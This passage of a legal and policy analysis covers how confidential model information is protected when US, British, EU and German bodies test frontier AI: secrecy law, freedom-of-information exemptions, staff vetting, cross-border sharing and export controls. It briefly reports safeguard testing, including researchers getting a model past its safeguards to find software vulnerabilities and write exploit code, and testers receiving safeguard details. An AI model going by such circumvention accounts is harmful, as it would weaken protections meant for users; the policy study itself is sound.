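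Protect Democracy fears that the executive branch could use secret rules to reward or punish companies. Allen (2026) points out in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that restricted the use of their technology. The index doesn't show that anyone has misused the framework. But outsiders would find it very hard to notice if officials favoured one company's customers when choosing trusted partners.

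As a rule of thumb, the government should keep information secret if publishing it would let a competitor copy something or an attacker break in. Such information includes model weights, the data recipe, customer lists and unpatched flaws. A confidentiality clause can be published, because it reveals nothing about any firm's model and would help firms decide whether to submit one.

Secret rules also put smaller developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could propose changes to the framework before it was final, but a start-up may see the secrecy terms only after it agrees to take part. The European Commission published its rules on model evaluations in draft and took comments from anyone, so firms could object to specific powers, such as the power to switch off their logs. Nothing obvious prevents the US government from publishing equivalent rules while keeping its test thresholds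 classified.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

CAISI had published findings on some of the models it tested, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2026 there were reports that officials had told it to stop publishing findings on frontier models. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, raised these reports with the national cyber director and the head of the White House science office.

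A halt reduces one risk for firms, because an unpublished report can't reveal how a model or its safeguards work. But CAISI could reduce that risk nearly as much by letting the firm check a draft for trade secrets and making the final decision itself.

Without reports, outsiders can't judge whether CAISI's tests are good or whether it treats firms equally. Customers also lose an independent source of information on which models are easy to hijack. Firms may lose too, since a developer whose model did well can no longer cite a public government assessment. If CAISI had tested foreign models whose weights anyone could download, their developers had the least to gain from the halt, because those weights were no longer secret.

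### AISI's agreements and legal basis

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute created it or gave it power to demand a model, so it depends on firms' consent, which Anthropic reportedly refused in September.

The memoranda of understanding that the British government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 cover cooperation in general and are not legally binding. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes an agreement with AISI, announced in May 2026 alongside its American one, to test the company's most advanced models and assess their safeguards.

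The AI Security Institute (AISI) has had very detailed access to some systems. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mentions internal tools and safeguard details that AISI received from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI also gave AISI internal policy guidance on biological misuse, switched off some protections during tests and stopped its automatic system from banning the testers' accounts. AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

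NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that AISI and CAISI did some of this work together. The British and American governments may therefore hold the same list of flaws under different laws.

### What the Official Secrets Act covers

The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime to disclose certain kinds of official information. It applies to civil servants and government contractors, including former ones. Its wording is clearer than that of the US Trade Secrets Act, which omits most contractors and may not apply to former officials.

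The British Official Secrets Act 1989 covers much less information, however. The law it replaced, section 2 of the Official Secrets Act 1911, covered nearly everything an official learned at work. The 1989 Act covers only a few subjects, mainly security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime. For most officials, a disclosure on these subjects is an offence only if it is also damaging in a way the Act defines. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

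Commercial information is not on the list. If an AISI engineer emailed the example firm's data recipe to a competitor in London, the engineer would probably not commit an offence under the 1989 Act. Two other kinds of information have better protection:

- **Unpatched flaws.** Section 4 covers information whose disclosure results in a crime or would be likely to do so. A list that lets readers hack into computers should qualify, even if no one has yet used it.
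- **Information from a foreign government.** Section 3 covers confidential information that Britain obtained from another state. If CAISI gave AISI the data recipe in confidence, section 3 could apply. It would not apply if the firm had sent the same document to AISI directly.

Section 8 of the Act also punishes carelessness. An official who fails to take reasonable care of a document can go to prison for up to three months, but only if disclosing that document would have been an offence. An official could therefore be prosecuted for leaving the list of flaws on a train, but probably not for leaving the data recipe there.

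Under section 2 of the newer National Security Act 2023, a person who obtains or discloses a trade secret without authority can face up to 14 years in prison if they act for or on behalf of a foreign power, or intend to benefit one. This would apply to an AISI employee who sold model weights to a foreign intelligence service, but not to one who took them to an ordinary commercial rival.

Parliament has given other business information stronger protection. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 covers much of what competition and consumer regulators learn about a business. Disclosing that information without authority is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and the duty not to disclose it lasts as long as the business exists. Extending this duty to AISI would close the largest gap in British criminal law for firms that submit models.

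### The law of confidence

For most commercial information, a firm would rely on the law of confidence, which judges developed and which applies without a contract. In *Coco v Clark* (1968), a dispute over the design of a moped engine, an English court set out what a claimant must normally prove:

1. The information was confidential in nature.
2. The recipient received it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence.
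3. The recipient used it without permission, to the owner's detriment.

The example firm should easily meet the first two requirements. The data recipe is secret, and any official who receives it for a safety test should understand that it is confidential. The duty also covers use, so AISI could not pass the recipe to officials who wanted to build a government model unless the firm agreed. Anyone who receives the recipe from a disloyal official is bound too, if they know or should know that it is confidential.

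The UK Supreme Court applied these principles to officials in *Ingenious Media v HMRC* (2016). A senior tax official had briefed two journalists off the record about the tax affairs of a businessman and his company. The tax authority argued that the briefing helped it maintain good press relations and might have produced useful information. The court held that the disclosure was unlawful and endorsed a general rule that a public body that receives confidential information for one purpose normally can't use it for another.

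The tax authority also had a statutory duty of secrecy, so AISI's position is not identical. But the ruling makes it hard for AISI to argue that officials may discuss a firm's secrets whenever doing so seems useful to the government.

The law of confidence has limits. The firm has to discover the leak, bring a case and pay lawyers, while the official faces no criminal record. A court order can stop further use of the recipe but can't make it secret again. An official who revealed that the firm had hidden a dangerous test result might also succeed with a public-interest defence, though it would be unlikely to cover the rest of the training log.

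### Requests under Britain's Freedom of Information Act

Anyone can request information from AISI's parent department under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Two exemptions matter most to firms.

Section 41 exempts information that the department obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person or another could sue. The exemption is absolute, so the department doesn't have to weigh the public interest separately. The public interest still matters indirectly, because it can be a defence to a claim for breach of confidence.

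Section 43 covers trade secrets and any information whose release would harm, or would be likely to harm, someone's commercial interests. The department may withhold such information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, it must release the information.

Suppose a journalist requests three documents about the example firm. The first is the data recipe, which the firm supplied in confidence. Section 41 should therefore protect it, and section 43 provides a second ground for withholding it.

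Section 41 may not cover a list of flaws that AISI found itself, because AISI did not obtain those findings from the firm. The same problem arises under Exemption 4 in the United States. But section 43 does not depend on where the information came from, and publishing unpatched flaws would clearly harm the firm. The public interest also favours secrecy until the firm has fixed the flaws. After that, AISI would have a weaker case for withholding the list, although it could still invoke the exemptions for national security and crime prevention.

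The last document is the testing agreement between AISI and the firm. In 2006 the Information Tribunal ruled on Derry City Council's contract with the airline Ryanair. It held that section 41 did not apply, because the council had negotiated the contract with Ryanair rather than obtained it from the airline. It also held that the public interest favoured disclosure under section 43. That contract was several years old, and AISI could argue that its own agreements are more sensitive, but the ruling gives a journalist in London a reasonable chance of seeing the secrecy terms of a testing agreement.

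The Act gives a firm no formal right to notice before a release. A government code of practice only advises departments to consult outsiders whose interests a release might affect, so a firm should require consultation in its agreement.

### American proposals for compulsory access

Congress could replace voluntary testing with legal duties. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

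| Proposal | Status | Access or approval | Main secrecy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Revised proposal | Government evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | One regulator gathers sensitive findings on many firms |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposal | Government approval before an advanced model's release | A firm that withholds information may be unable to release its model |
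| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators learn training methods that they can't forget |

Unless Congress provided otherwise, the Trade Secrets Act would bind the new regulator's employees in each case, and Exemption 4 would cover what firms submit. The gaps in those laws would remain and would matter most under the SAFE AI Act if the evaluators were contractors.

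Compulsory access could also remove protections firms have now. The law on critical infrastructure information protects only voluntary submissions. The five-year protection for joint research results requires a cooperative agreement, and a compulsory inspection is unlikely to count as one. A list of flaws that the regulator itself found could then fall outside both the five-year protection and Exemption 4.

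Congress could protect evaluation results by giving them their own exemption from FOIA. Since 2009, any such new law must expressly cite Exemption 3. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act offers useful wording for penalties because it applies to "any person" who willfully discloses protected information. A good secrecy clause would also restrict what other agencies may do with the material.

An explicit promise of secrecy would strengthen an AI firm's position in court, and its wording could decide whether the firm has a claim to compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing or using trade secrets it had received under a statutory promise of confidentiality. Companies that had submitted data without such a promise had no similar claim.

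None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so a firm might also have to give information to state agencies, which have their own public-records laws. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if the new Congress passed it in January, evaluators would probably not enter AI companies under it before mid-2028.

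## How are the people who see the material vetted?

The checks on people who see a firm's secrets differ greatly between CAISI, AISI and the AI Office. CAISI employs only US citizens and requires a top-level clearance for some posts. AISI hires technical staff of almost any nationality, and recent AI Office job notices don't mention clearance. A security clearance mainly tests whether someone is a risk to the state, and it doesn't stop a tester from owning shares in a firm's competitor or leaving to work for it.

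### What a clearance investigation checks

The British government's guide *National security vetting* (2024) describes several levels of vetting. Four of them matter most for AI testing, and each includes the checks of the level before it:

| Level | What it gives access to | Main checks | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline check (BPSS) | Information marked OFFICIAL | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | None listed |
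| Counter-terrorist check (CTC) | People, places or information at risk from terrorists | Security questionnaire, spent convictions, records of the Security Service (MI5) | After 10 years |
| Security check (SC) | Frequent, uncontrolled access to SECRET material | Credit and financial history | After 10 years |
| Developed vetting (DV) | Frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material | Full review of finances, long interview, interviews with referees | After 7 years |

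Some contractors face a review sooner, and officials can review anyone's clearance early.

The baseline check may be all that the rules require for a commercial secret, although it is not formally a clearance. British departments normally mark sensitive commercial information OFFICIAL, the lowest marking. Under the general rules, an official could therefore read the example firm's data recipe without a check of their debts or of MI5's records. AISI can set a stricter rule for particular posts.

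Developed vetting goes much further and includes an interview that usually lasts about three hours and covers loyalty, family, money, drugs, foreign travel and general political views, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the vetting agency's guidance for applicants. The interviewer wants to know whether someone could bribe or blackmail the applicant. An embarrassing secret usually matters little if the applicant is open about it, but they can lose the clearance if they lie about it.

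In the United States, applicants for a Secret or Top Secret clearance fill in a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. For Top Secret, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials then judge the results against 13 guidelines, which include allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and financial trouble. Some posts also require access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence that could reveal secret sources or methods. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can get a clearance.

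### Who decides, and how long it takes

In Britain, either the vetting agency (UKSV), the department that needs the clearance, or a security unit shared by several departments decides whether to grant it. The employer sponsors the application and owns the clearance, so an engineer can't get one in advance to look for work at AISI. Employees and contractors who are refused a clearance or lose one can appeal inside the organisation and then usually to an independent panel, but applicants without a job offer can't appeal.

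In the United States, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most background investigations. The agency that employs the person normally decides the result, but DCSA decides for most contractors.

UKSV aims to finish 85% of counter-terrorist and security checks within 25 days, and 85% of developed vetting within 95 days. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that it completed only 7% of developed vetting cases on time in April 2022, and that renewals were taking 255 days on average that November. Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025) that the agency was meeting all its targets again. Outsiders can't easily check this because the government does not disclose detailed performance data, as Jarvis confirmed in *Defence* (2026) when an MP asked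 about the longest waits.

American figures vary with what they measure. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives averages of 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret in early 2026, the fastest in more than a decade. But these figures cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest 10% of cases. For defence contractors, the news site ClearanceJobs reported the time from start to finish for a first Top Secret clearance:

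20 days to start the case + 97 days to investigate + 126 days to decide = 243 days

More than half of that time passes after the investigators have finished, so faster investigations alone would not solve the problem. A first Secret clearance took 197 days.

None of the American figures is very reliable. Jones noticed in *DCSA Processing Times* that official reports gave two different averages for Secret clearances in the same quarter, 104 days and 92 days, without mentioning the change. In December 2025 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that 86% of the agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, according to the recruitment blog post *What DCSA Actually Does*.

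After granting a clearance, the US government now uses continuous vetting, an automated check of criminal, financial and other records. This has largely replaced full reinvestigations every five or ten years. A new arrest or large debt can trigger an alert within days, whereas a British official might not have a formal review for years. Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that, after contractors complained, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) was collecting more information on how it resolves these alerts.

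### CAISI

All CAISSI employees must be US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. CAISSI is the new name for CAISI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but some NIST documents still use the older name.

Citizenship is the only security condition that NIST lists for every job at CAISI, and much of the centre's testing is unclassified. Some posts require more. A NIST notice for a specialist in hacking abilities accepted only applicants who already held a Top Secret clearance with SCI access. The successful applicant also had to pass a drug test and report their financial interests every year. CAISI set the same clearance and disclosure conditions for the head of its chemical and biological tests.

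NIST's rules for visiting researchers are less clear. Its two main campuses have about 3,360 employees and 4,140 visiting associates, according to Physics Today (2026), though most of them do not work on AI. In early 2026, managers told foreign researchers verbally that they could stay for only three years and that reviews would start with people from "high risk" countries such as China and Iran. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) revealed these policies, and in March NIST's acting director wrote to researchers that there was no nationality ban or time limit, but that NIST was still reviewing its security rules.

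CAISI also takes visiting researchers through a programme of the National Academies. CAISI's citizenship rule refers to employment, so it may not apply to every visitor. A visitor who isn't a federal employee would generally fall outside the Trade Secrets Act too, so the example firm should ask whether any such visitor will see its model.

### AISI

Vetting at AISI varies by role, and some roles need none, according to its *Careers* page. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Applicants for other jobs must meet the civil service's stricter nationality rules, for instance by having Commonwealth citizenship or settled status.

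The vetting system excludes many foreigners from the most sensitive work. Applicants usually need at least two years of recent residence in Britain for the counter-terrorist and security checks, and ten for developed vetting, the highest of these clearances. The AI Security Institute's 2025 job notice *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* required a security check and a willingness to undergo developed vetting if necessary.

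AISI doesn't publish a list of which staff roles have access to which secrets. A firm could ask for one before it hands over a model, and require a security check for anyone who will see unpatched flaws.

### The AI Office

The AI Office expects to recruit about 40 people to its enforcement team in 2027, including specialists in testing models and protecting their weights. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) requires them to be EU citizens and to provide character references. It mentions rules on conflicts of interest but not a security clearance. The European Commission's (2025) notice for a team leader had similar conditions.

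Some AI Office staff may have a security clearance, since the Commission's security rules require one to handle EU classified information above the lowest level. But a firm's training details are not normally classified, so an inspector could see them without a clearance.

Member states also lend experts to the Commission. The terms for one such post (European Commission, 2025) bind the expert to confidentiality and loyalty but require a security clearance only for staff posted to EU delegations. Some of the Commission's contracts for outside IT specialists are stricter and are open only to people who could get a clearance.

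Contracts for the new enforcement staff initially last one year and can last six at most. The AI Office will therefore regularly lose people who know the secrets of several competing developers, and the rules on their later employment will matter more to firms than background checks.

### Germany's new institute

Germany's National Security Council approved an AI Security Institute on 8 June 2026. It has no building or permanent legal form yet. According to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, a small core was working by August at two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency.

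The German government has not announced how it will vet the staff. Anyone who handles material classified above the lowest level would need a check under the country's general vetting law. As in the other countries, it is unclear whether people who see only unclassified commercial secrets would be vetted.

LawAI suggests turning the institute into a federally owned company, mainly so that it can pay experts more than ordinary public bodies do. Firms should then ask for a formal assurance that the institute's employees count as public officials under section 203 of the Criminal Code, which punishes leaks of business secrets.

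LawAI raises another problem that vetting would not solve. The Federal Network Agency also enforces the AI Act. If a developer volunteered information to the institute, the agency could use it to ask the Commission to act against that developer. This could happen even if everyone involved were loyal to Germany and broke no secrecy rule. LawAI therefore wants the institute to share only general findings with the two agencies, and no confidential information about particular developers.

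### The clearance rule in the AI Act

Article 78(3) of the European Union's AI Act contains a clearance requirement that applies when a law-enforcement, immigration or asylum authority is itself the provider of certain high-risk systems for biometrics, law enforcement, or migration and border control. An authority can be the provider because, for instance, it developed the system and uses it under its own name. The requirement doesn't protect commercial models in general.

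The technical documentation for such a system stays on the authority's premises. A market surveillance authority can demand immediate access or a copy, but only its staff with "the appropriate level of security clearance" may read either. The Act doesn't define this level.

An inspector needs a clearance to read the documents for a face-recognition system that a police force built itself. If the force buys a similar system, the company that sold it is normally the provider, and the inspector can read the documents without a clearance. The rule therefore protects police methods rather than the company's trade secrets.

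The same paragraph restricts disclosure of information that authorities exchange in confidence. If police or migration authorities use one of these systems and disclosure would endanger public and national security, the authority holding the information must first consult the authority that supplied it and the user of the system, but it need not consult the company that made the system.

### Shares in a competitor

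A clearance investigation and a conflict-of-interest check can use the same facts for different purposes. In developed vetting, the applicant may have to show statements of savings and investments. If these include shares in a competitor of the example firm, the investigator wants to know whether the applicant is in financial trouble or open to bribery. A wealthy, honest shareholder could easily pass and still have a conflict of interest. One EU agency's job notice, *Information Security & Secure Communication Officer*, lists a clearance and the absence of conflicting interests as separate conditions.

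Rules on shareholdings therefore come from elsewhere:

- **United States.** It is a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests or those of their spouse or minor children. Small holdings in listed companies are exempt, up to $15,000 in the company under test and up to $25,000 in others that the matter affects.
- **Britain.** Civil servants must declare shares whose value they could increase through their official position, and follow their department's instructions on keeping or selling them.
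- **European Union.** Commission staff must not handle a matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. They also can't keep such an interest in companies under the Commission's authority.

These rules should stop a tester from evaluating a model while holding a large stake in its developer. They may work less well when the tester owns shares in a competitor, because officials could disagree about whether a confidential test affects the competitor's value.

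### Moving between a laboratory and its tester

Many of the best testers learned their skills at AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining. Such people may still hold shares in a former employer, and shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell.

A US federal employee who left a company within the past year should normally stay out of matters involving that company if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. The Commission examines candidates' interests before hiring them. British departments mostly manage these conflicts by having staff declare their interests and by changing their duties.

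The American rule is designed to prevent favouritism, so it protects competitors' secrets poorly. It would keep a former OpenAI engineer from testing OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's. Anthropic might face a greater risk than OpenAI if that engineer intended to return to OpenAI after a year or two.

Rules on later jobs also differ. US law permanently bans former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or investigation, that they worked on personally and substantially. It doesn't generally ban them from joining a competitor of a company whose model they tested, so a former CAISI tester could advise the competitor's engineers as long as they didn't lobby the government on that matter or disclose secrets.

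For up to two years after leaving, British civil servants may need permission to take a new job. Even junior staff must apply if they have seen commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors, which is the situation an AI firm would worry about. The department can impose a waiting period or restrict the person's work. But these rules are conditions of employment, not criminal law, so a department has little power over someone who ignores them.

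The Commission's power to forbid certain jobs is stronger on paper, but a firm can't count on the Commission to use it.

A clearance does not cover any of these later moves. A firm that wants a waiting period should put it in the testing agreement, where it could also ask for the testers' names and a declaration of their interests.

### Strict vetting and the shortage of experts

CAISI advertised its cyber post under a special hiring power for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", but accepted only applicants with a current security clearance. That requirement rules out most people who have spent their careers at AI companies.

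The alternative is to hire people first and wait for their clearances. If a Top Secret clearance took the 243 days that contractors face, an engineer who applied on 1 January would get it around 1 September. Executive Order 14409, which also requires "appropriate" insider-risk measures, gives the government at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed ones by about four months, anyone could download an equally good model long before the engineer was allowed to test the closed one in a classified setting.

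Limits on nationality shrink the pool of available experts too. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) warned that NIST's reported cap on foreign researchers would hurt emerging fields in which American industry relies heavily on foreign talent. A source told Boulder Reporting Lab that the uncertainty alone had driven some researchers away. Governments also have to compete with private employers on pay. LawAI cites a survey which found that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists had risen by 45% since 2023. A candidate with a private offer may not wait eight months for a clearance.

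The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models under the executive order. The centres already have secure facilities, and they don't depend on developers' money because their outside work is limited. Using them would reduce the shortage and the conflicts of interest. But their employees are contractors, so the Trade Secrets Act generally wouldn't bind them.

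Matching the checks to the material makes more sense than vetting everyone to the highest level. Foreign intelligence services want weights and unpatched flaws, so a security clearance is worth the delay for people who can copy them. A competitor is at least as likely as an intelligence service to buy a data recipe. Rules on staff shareholdings and later jobs address that risk with much less burden than a clearance, and they exclude fewer foreign experts.

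### Why another country's clearance doesn't count

A clearance is one government's judgement that a person can be trusted with its secrets. British vetting relies on British police and MI5 records and doesn't test whether someone would put American interests first. CAISI therefore has no duty to accept an AISI researcher's clearance, and a British citizen with developed vetting still can't take a CAISI job.

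Mutual security agreements partly bridge this gap. Britain and the United States have had one since 1961, and the EU has agreements with both. They typically work as follows:

1. The governments agree which of their classification levels are equivalent.
2. Each promises to protect the other's information about as well as its own at that level.
3. Each lets only people with a suitable clearance and a need for the information see it.
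4. Before a visit or a joint project, the home government confirms the person's clearance to the host.

Officials may need a British security check or developed vetting to read classified material from another country. The EU has gone further, and the agency notice that separates clearances from conflicts of interest accepts either a national or an EU certificate. An investigation by a person's own country can therefore give them access to files that belong to all the member states.

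These agreements never require a government to share a particular file. Many also bar citizens of a third country from seeing the information unless the government that supplied it consents. If CAISI shared classified test results with AISI, some of AISI's foreign experts might have to leave the project. An international inspectorate with staff from dozens of countries would face this problem on a much larger scale.

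The agreements also cover only classified information. If CAISI sent the example firm's data recipe to AISI as an ordinary commercial document, the security agreement would not require anyone at AISI to have a clearance before opening it. The US government could classify the recipe first if disclosure would harm national security, but then the firm's own engineers might need clearances to discuss the government's version with the testers.

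## Can a national body pass the information to another country?

National bodies can sometimes pass a firm's secrets abroad, but the EU, the United States, Britain and China all lack a law designed for sending them to an international AI inspectorate. The EU's AI Act allows exchanges with foreign regulators under conditions that no published AI agreement appears to meet. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from using two American models for 18 days, and in September its request alone was enough to get firms to withhold new models from Britain.

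### Sharing with foreign regulators under Article 78(5)

Article 78(5) of the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU. It sets three conditions:

1. The exchange is necessary.
2. It complies with the relevant provisions of international and trade agreements.
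3. The two sides have concluded a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality".

The paragraph doesn't mention notified bodies or outside experts, so a private laboratory that had checked a hiring tool could not use it to send the file to CAISI. But it doesn't exclude any type of material, and as worded it would let the Commission send the example firm's data recipe or source code to a foreign regulator without telling the firm.

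Member states can make their own confidentiality arrangements with non-EU countries. If a national authority obtains model information through the AI Office, Article 78(5) does not expressly require it to get the Office's consent before sending that information abroad. A firm's secrets could therefore leave the EU through the member state that negotiated the weakest terms.

The Act does not define "adequate" or assign anyone to check it. EU privacy law has a similar test for personal data sent abroad, but it lists what the Commission must examine. The Court of Justice has also required protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. A court might be less strict about trade secrets, because the privacy ruling relied on the fundamental rights to privacy and data protection.

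An adequate arrangement should at least match what Article 78 requires inside the EU: a duty of secrecy for everyone who sees the material, secure storage, and deletion. It should also forbid onward transfer without the sender's consent, since Article 78 would not bind the foreign regulator.

By this standard, the United States offers only partial protection. The Trade Secrets Act covers what federal employees learn from a foreign government, but it omits most contractors. Britain does better because its Official Secrets Act protects the confidential information of both other states and international organisations such as the EU.

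Medicine regulators already have a working arrangement for sharing trade secrets with other countries. In 2012 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to give foreign governments trade secrets from its factory inspections if it first certified that those governments could protect them. In 2017 the FDA signed a commitment with the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency that let it share full inspection reports. Congress could use the 2012 law as a template for AI, although a drug factory's inspection report is less useful to a rival than a copy of a model.

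### Is an inspectorate a foreign regulator?

An international inspectorate does not fit the wording of Article 78(5), because it belongs to all the treaty's members and is not an authority "of" any third country. Article 78(5) allows multilateral confidentiality arrangements, but this only means that several countries can sign one. The EU's privacy law, by contrast, expressly covers transfers to "a third country or an international organisation", so the EU's legislators could have included international bodies in Article 78(5) but did not.

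The three conditions would have little purpose if the paragraph permitted certain exchanges without forbidding others. The Commission could then avoid the conditions whenever it liked by sending material to an inspectorate under the general duty of confidentiality, provided the inspectorate kept it secret.

The EU could solve the problem without amending the Act if it joined the treaty itself. Treaties that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states and prevail over ordinary EU legislation. The treaty would need a clear duty to send specified information to the inspectorate. If only the member states joined, they would still have to comply with Article 78(5).

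No published AI agreement appears to be the kind of confidentiality arrangement required. The AI Office agreed with Singapore's AI Safety Institute to exchange information and test models jointly, according to EU Reporter. *EU-UK digital cooperation*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), describes cooperation between the EU and Britain as mainly dialogue, exchange of information and updates on regulation. Germany and Britain agreed in June 2026 to share best practice on evaluating AI. Their *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, reproduced by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, acknowledges the AI Office's powers but contains no terms on confidentiality.

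*Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of engagement between the AI Office and AISI: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. Current relations seem closest to communication. At that level, regulators can exchange testing methods without revealing anything about a particular firm, whereas under a treaty they would exchange the firm's own material.

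### When a conversation is an export

American export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for commercial items that may also have military uses, a firm that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

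A conversation or a look at a screen counts as a release if it reveals the technology. If a French inspector in San Francisco read a training method on an engineer's monitor, the example firm would have exported the method to France. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents or refugees.

Whether the firm needs a licence depends on the technology, the country and the recipient. In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the list of controlled technology. Its rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with exceptions for many allies. In May 2025, days before firms had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

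In practice, weights have therefore had no special licence requirement, and firms can generally send them to most countries under the ordinary rules. Firms still need a licence for embargoed countries, for recipients on the government's restricted lists and for certain end uses, such as in weapons of mass destruction. The regulations don't cover open weights because their developers have published them.

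The US Commerce Department can write to a single firm and require an export licence for a particular product. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the department increasingly uses these "is informed" letters and has sent them to the chipmaker Nvidia about exports to China. The department doesn't have to publish a proposal or take comments first, so a firm might need a licence for a model that it could lawfully have sent abroad earlier the same day.

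### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter, quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, ordering the company to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

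The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small, because every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including much weaker ones.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's directive expanded the reach of laws on transfers of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model, which raised doubts about whether it was legal. Someone who only queries a model never receives its weights or training methods. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, challenged the directive in court.

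On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments.

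A dispute over foreign access ended with Anthropic promising its own government more sensitive information. The company's published commitments include giving government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and to assign technical staff to help with government tests.

The letter made no exception for allied officials. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had used both models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The directive would have barred AISI's British staff from continuing to use them, even if their testing agreement allowed it. Most international inspectors would also be foreign nationals in the United States, so a similar letter could stop an inspection within 90 minutes.

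### How AISI lost early access and regained it

According to AISI, the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. Later that year they jointly evaluated an Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1 before release. This cooperation depended on the goodwill of the firms and, as became clear in 2026, the White House.

In early September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. On 24 September Politico reported a possible reason: the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this report the next day. A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before the models went to partners. The official defended the request with the words "because they're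 American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

That policy is compatible with AISI's early access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because American officials had also previewed a model before the June release and may have done so first. But in September Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, and AISI's director acknowledged that the institute had no access to it.

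The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports, though the interruption had begun earlier for Mythos 5.1.

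Narayan would not promise that the arrangement was permanent. He said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long any outcome will last (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

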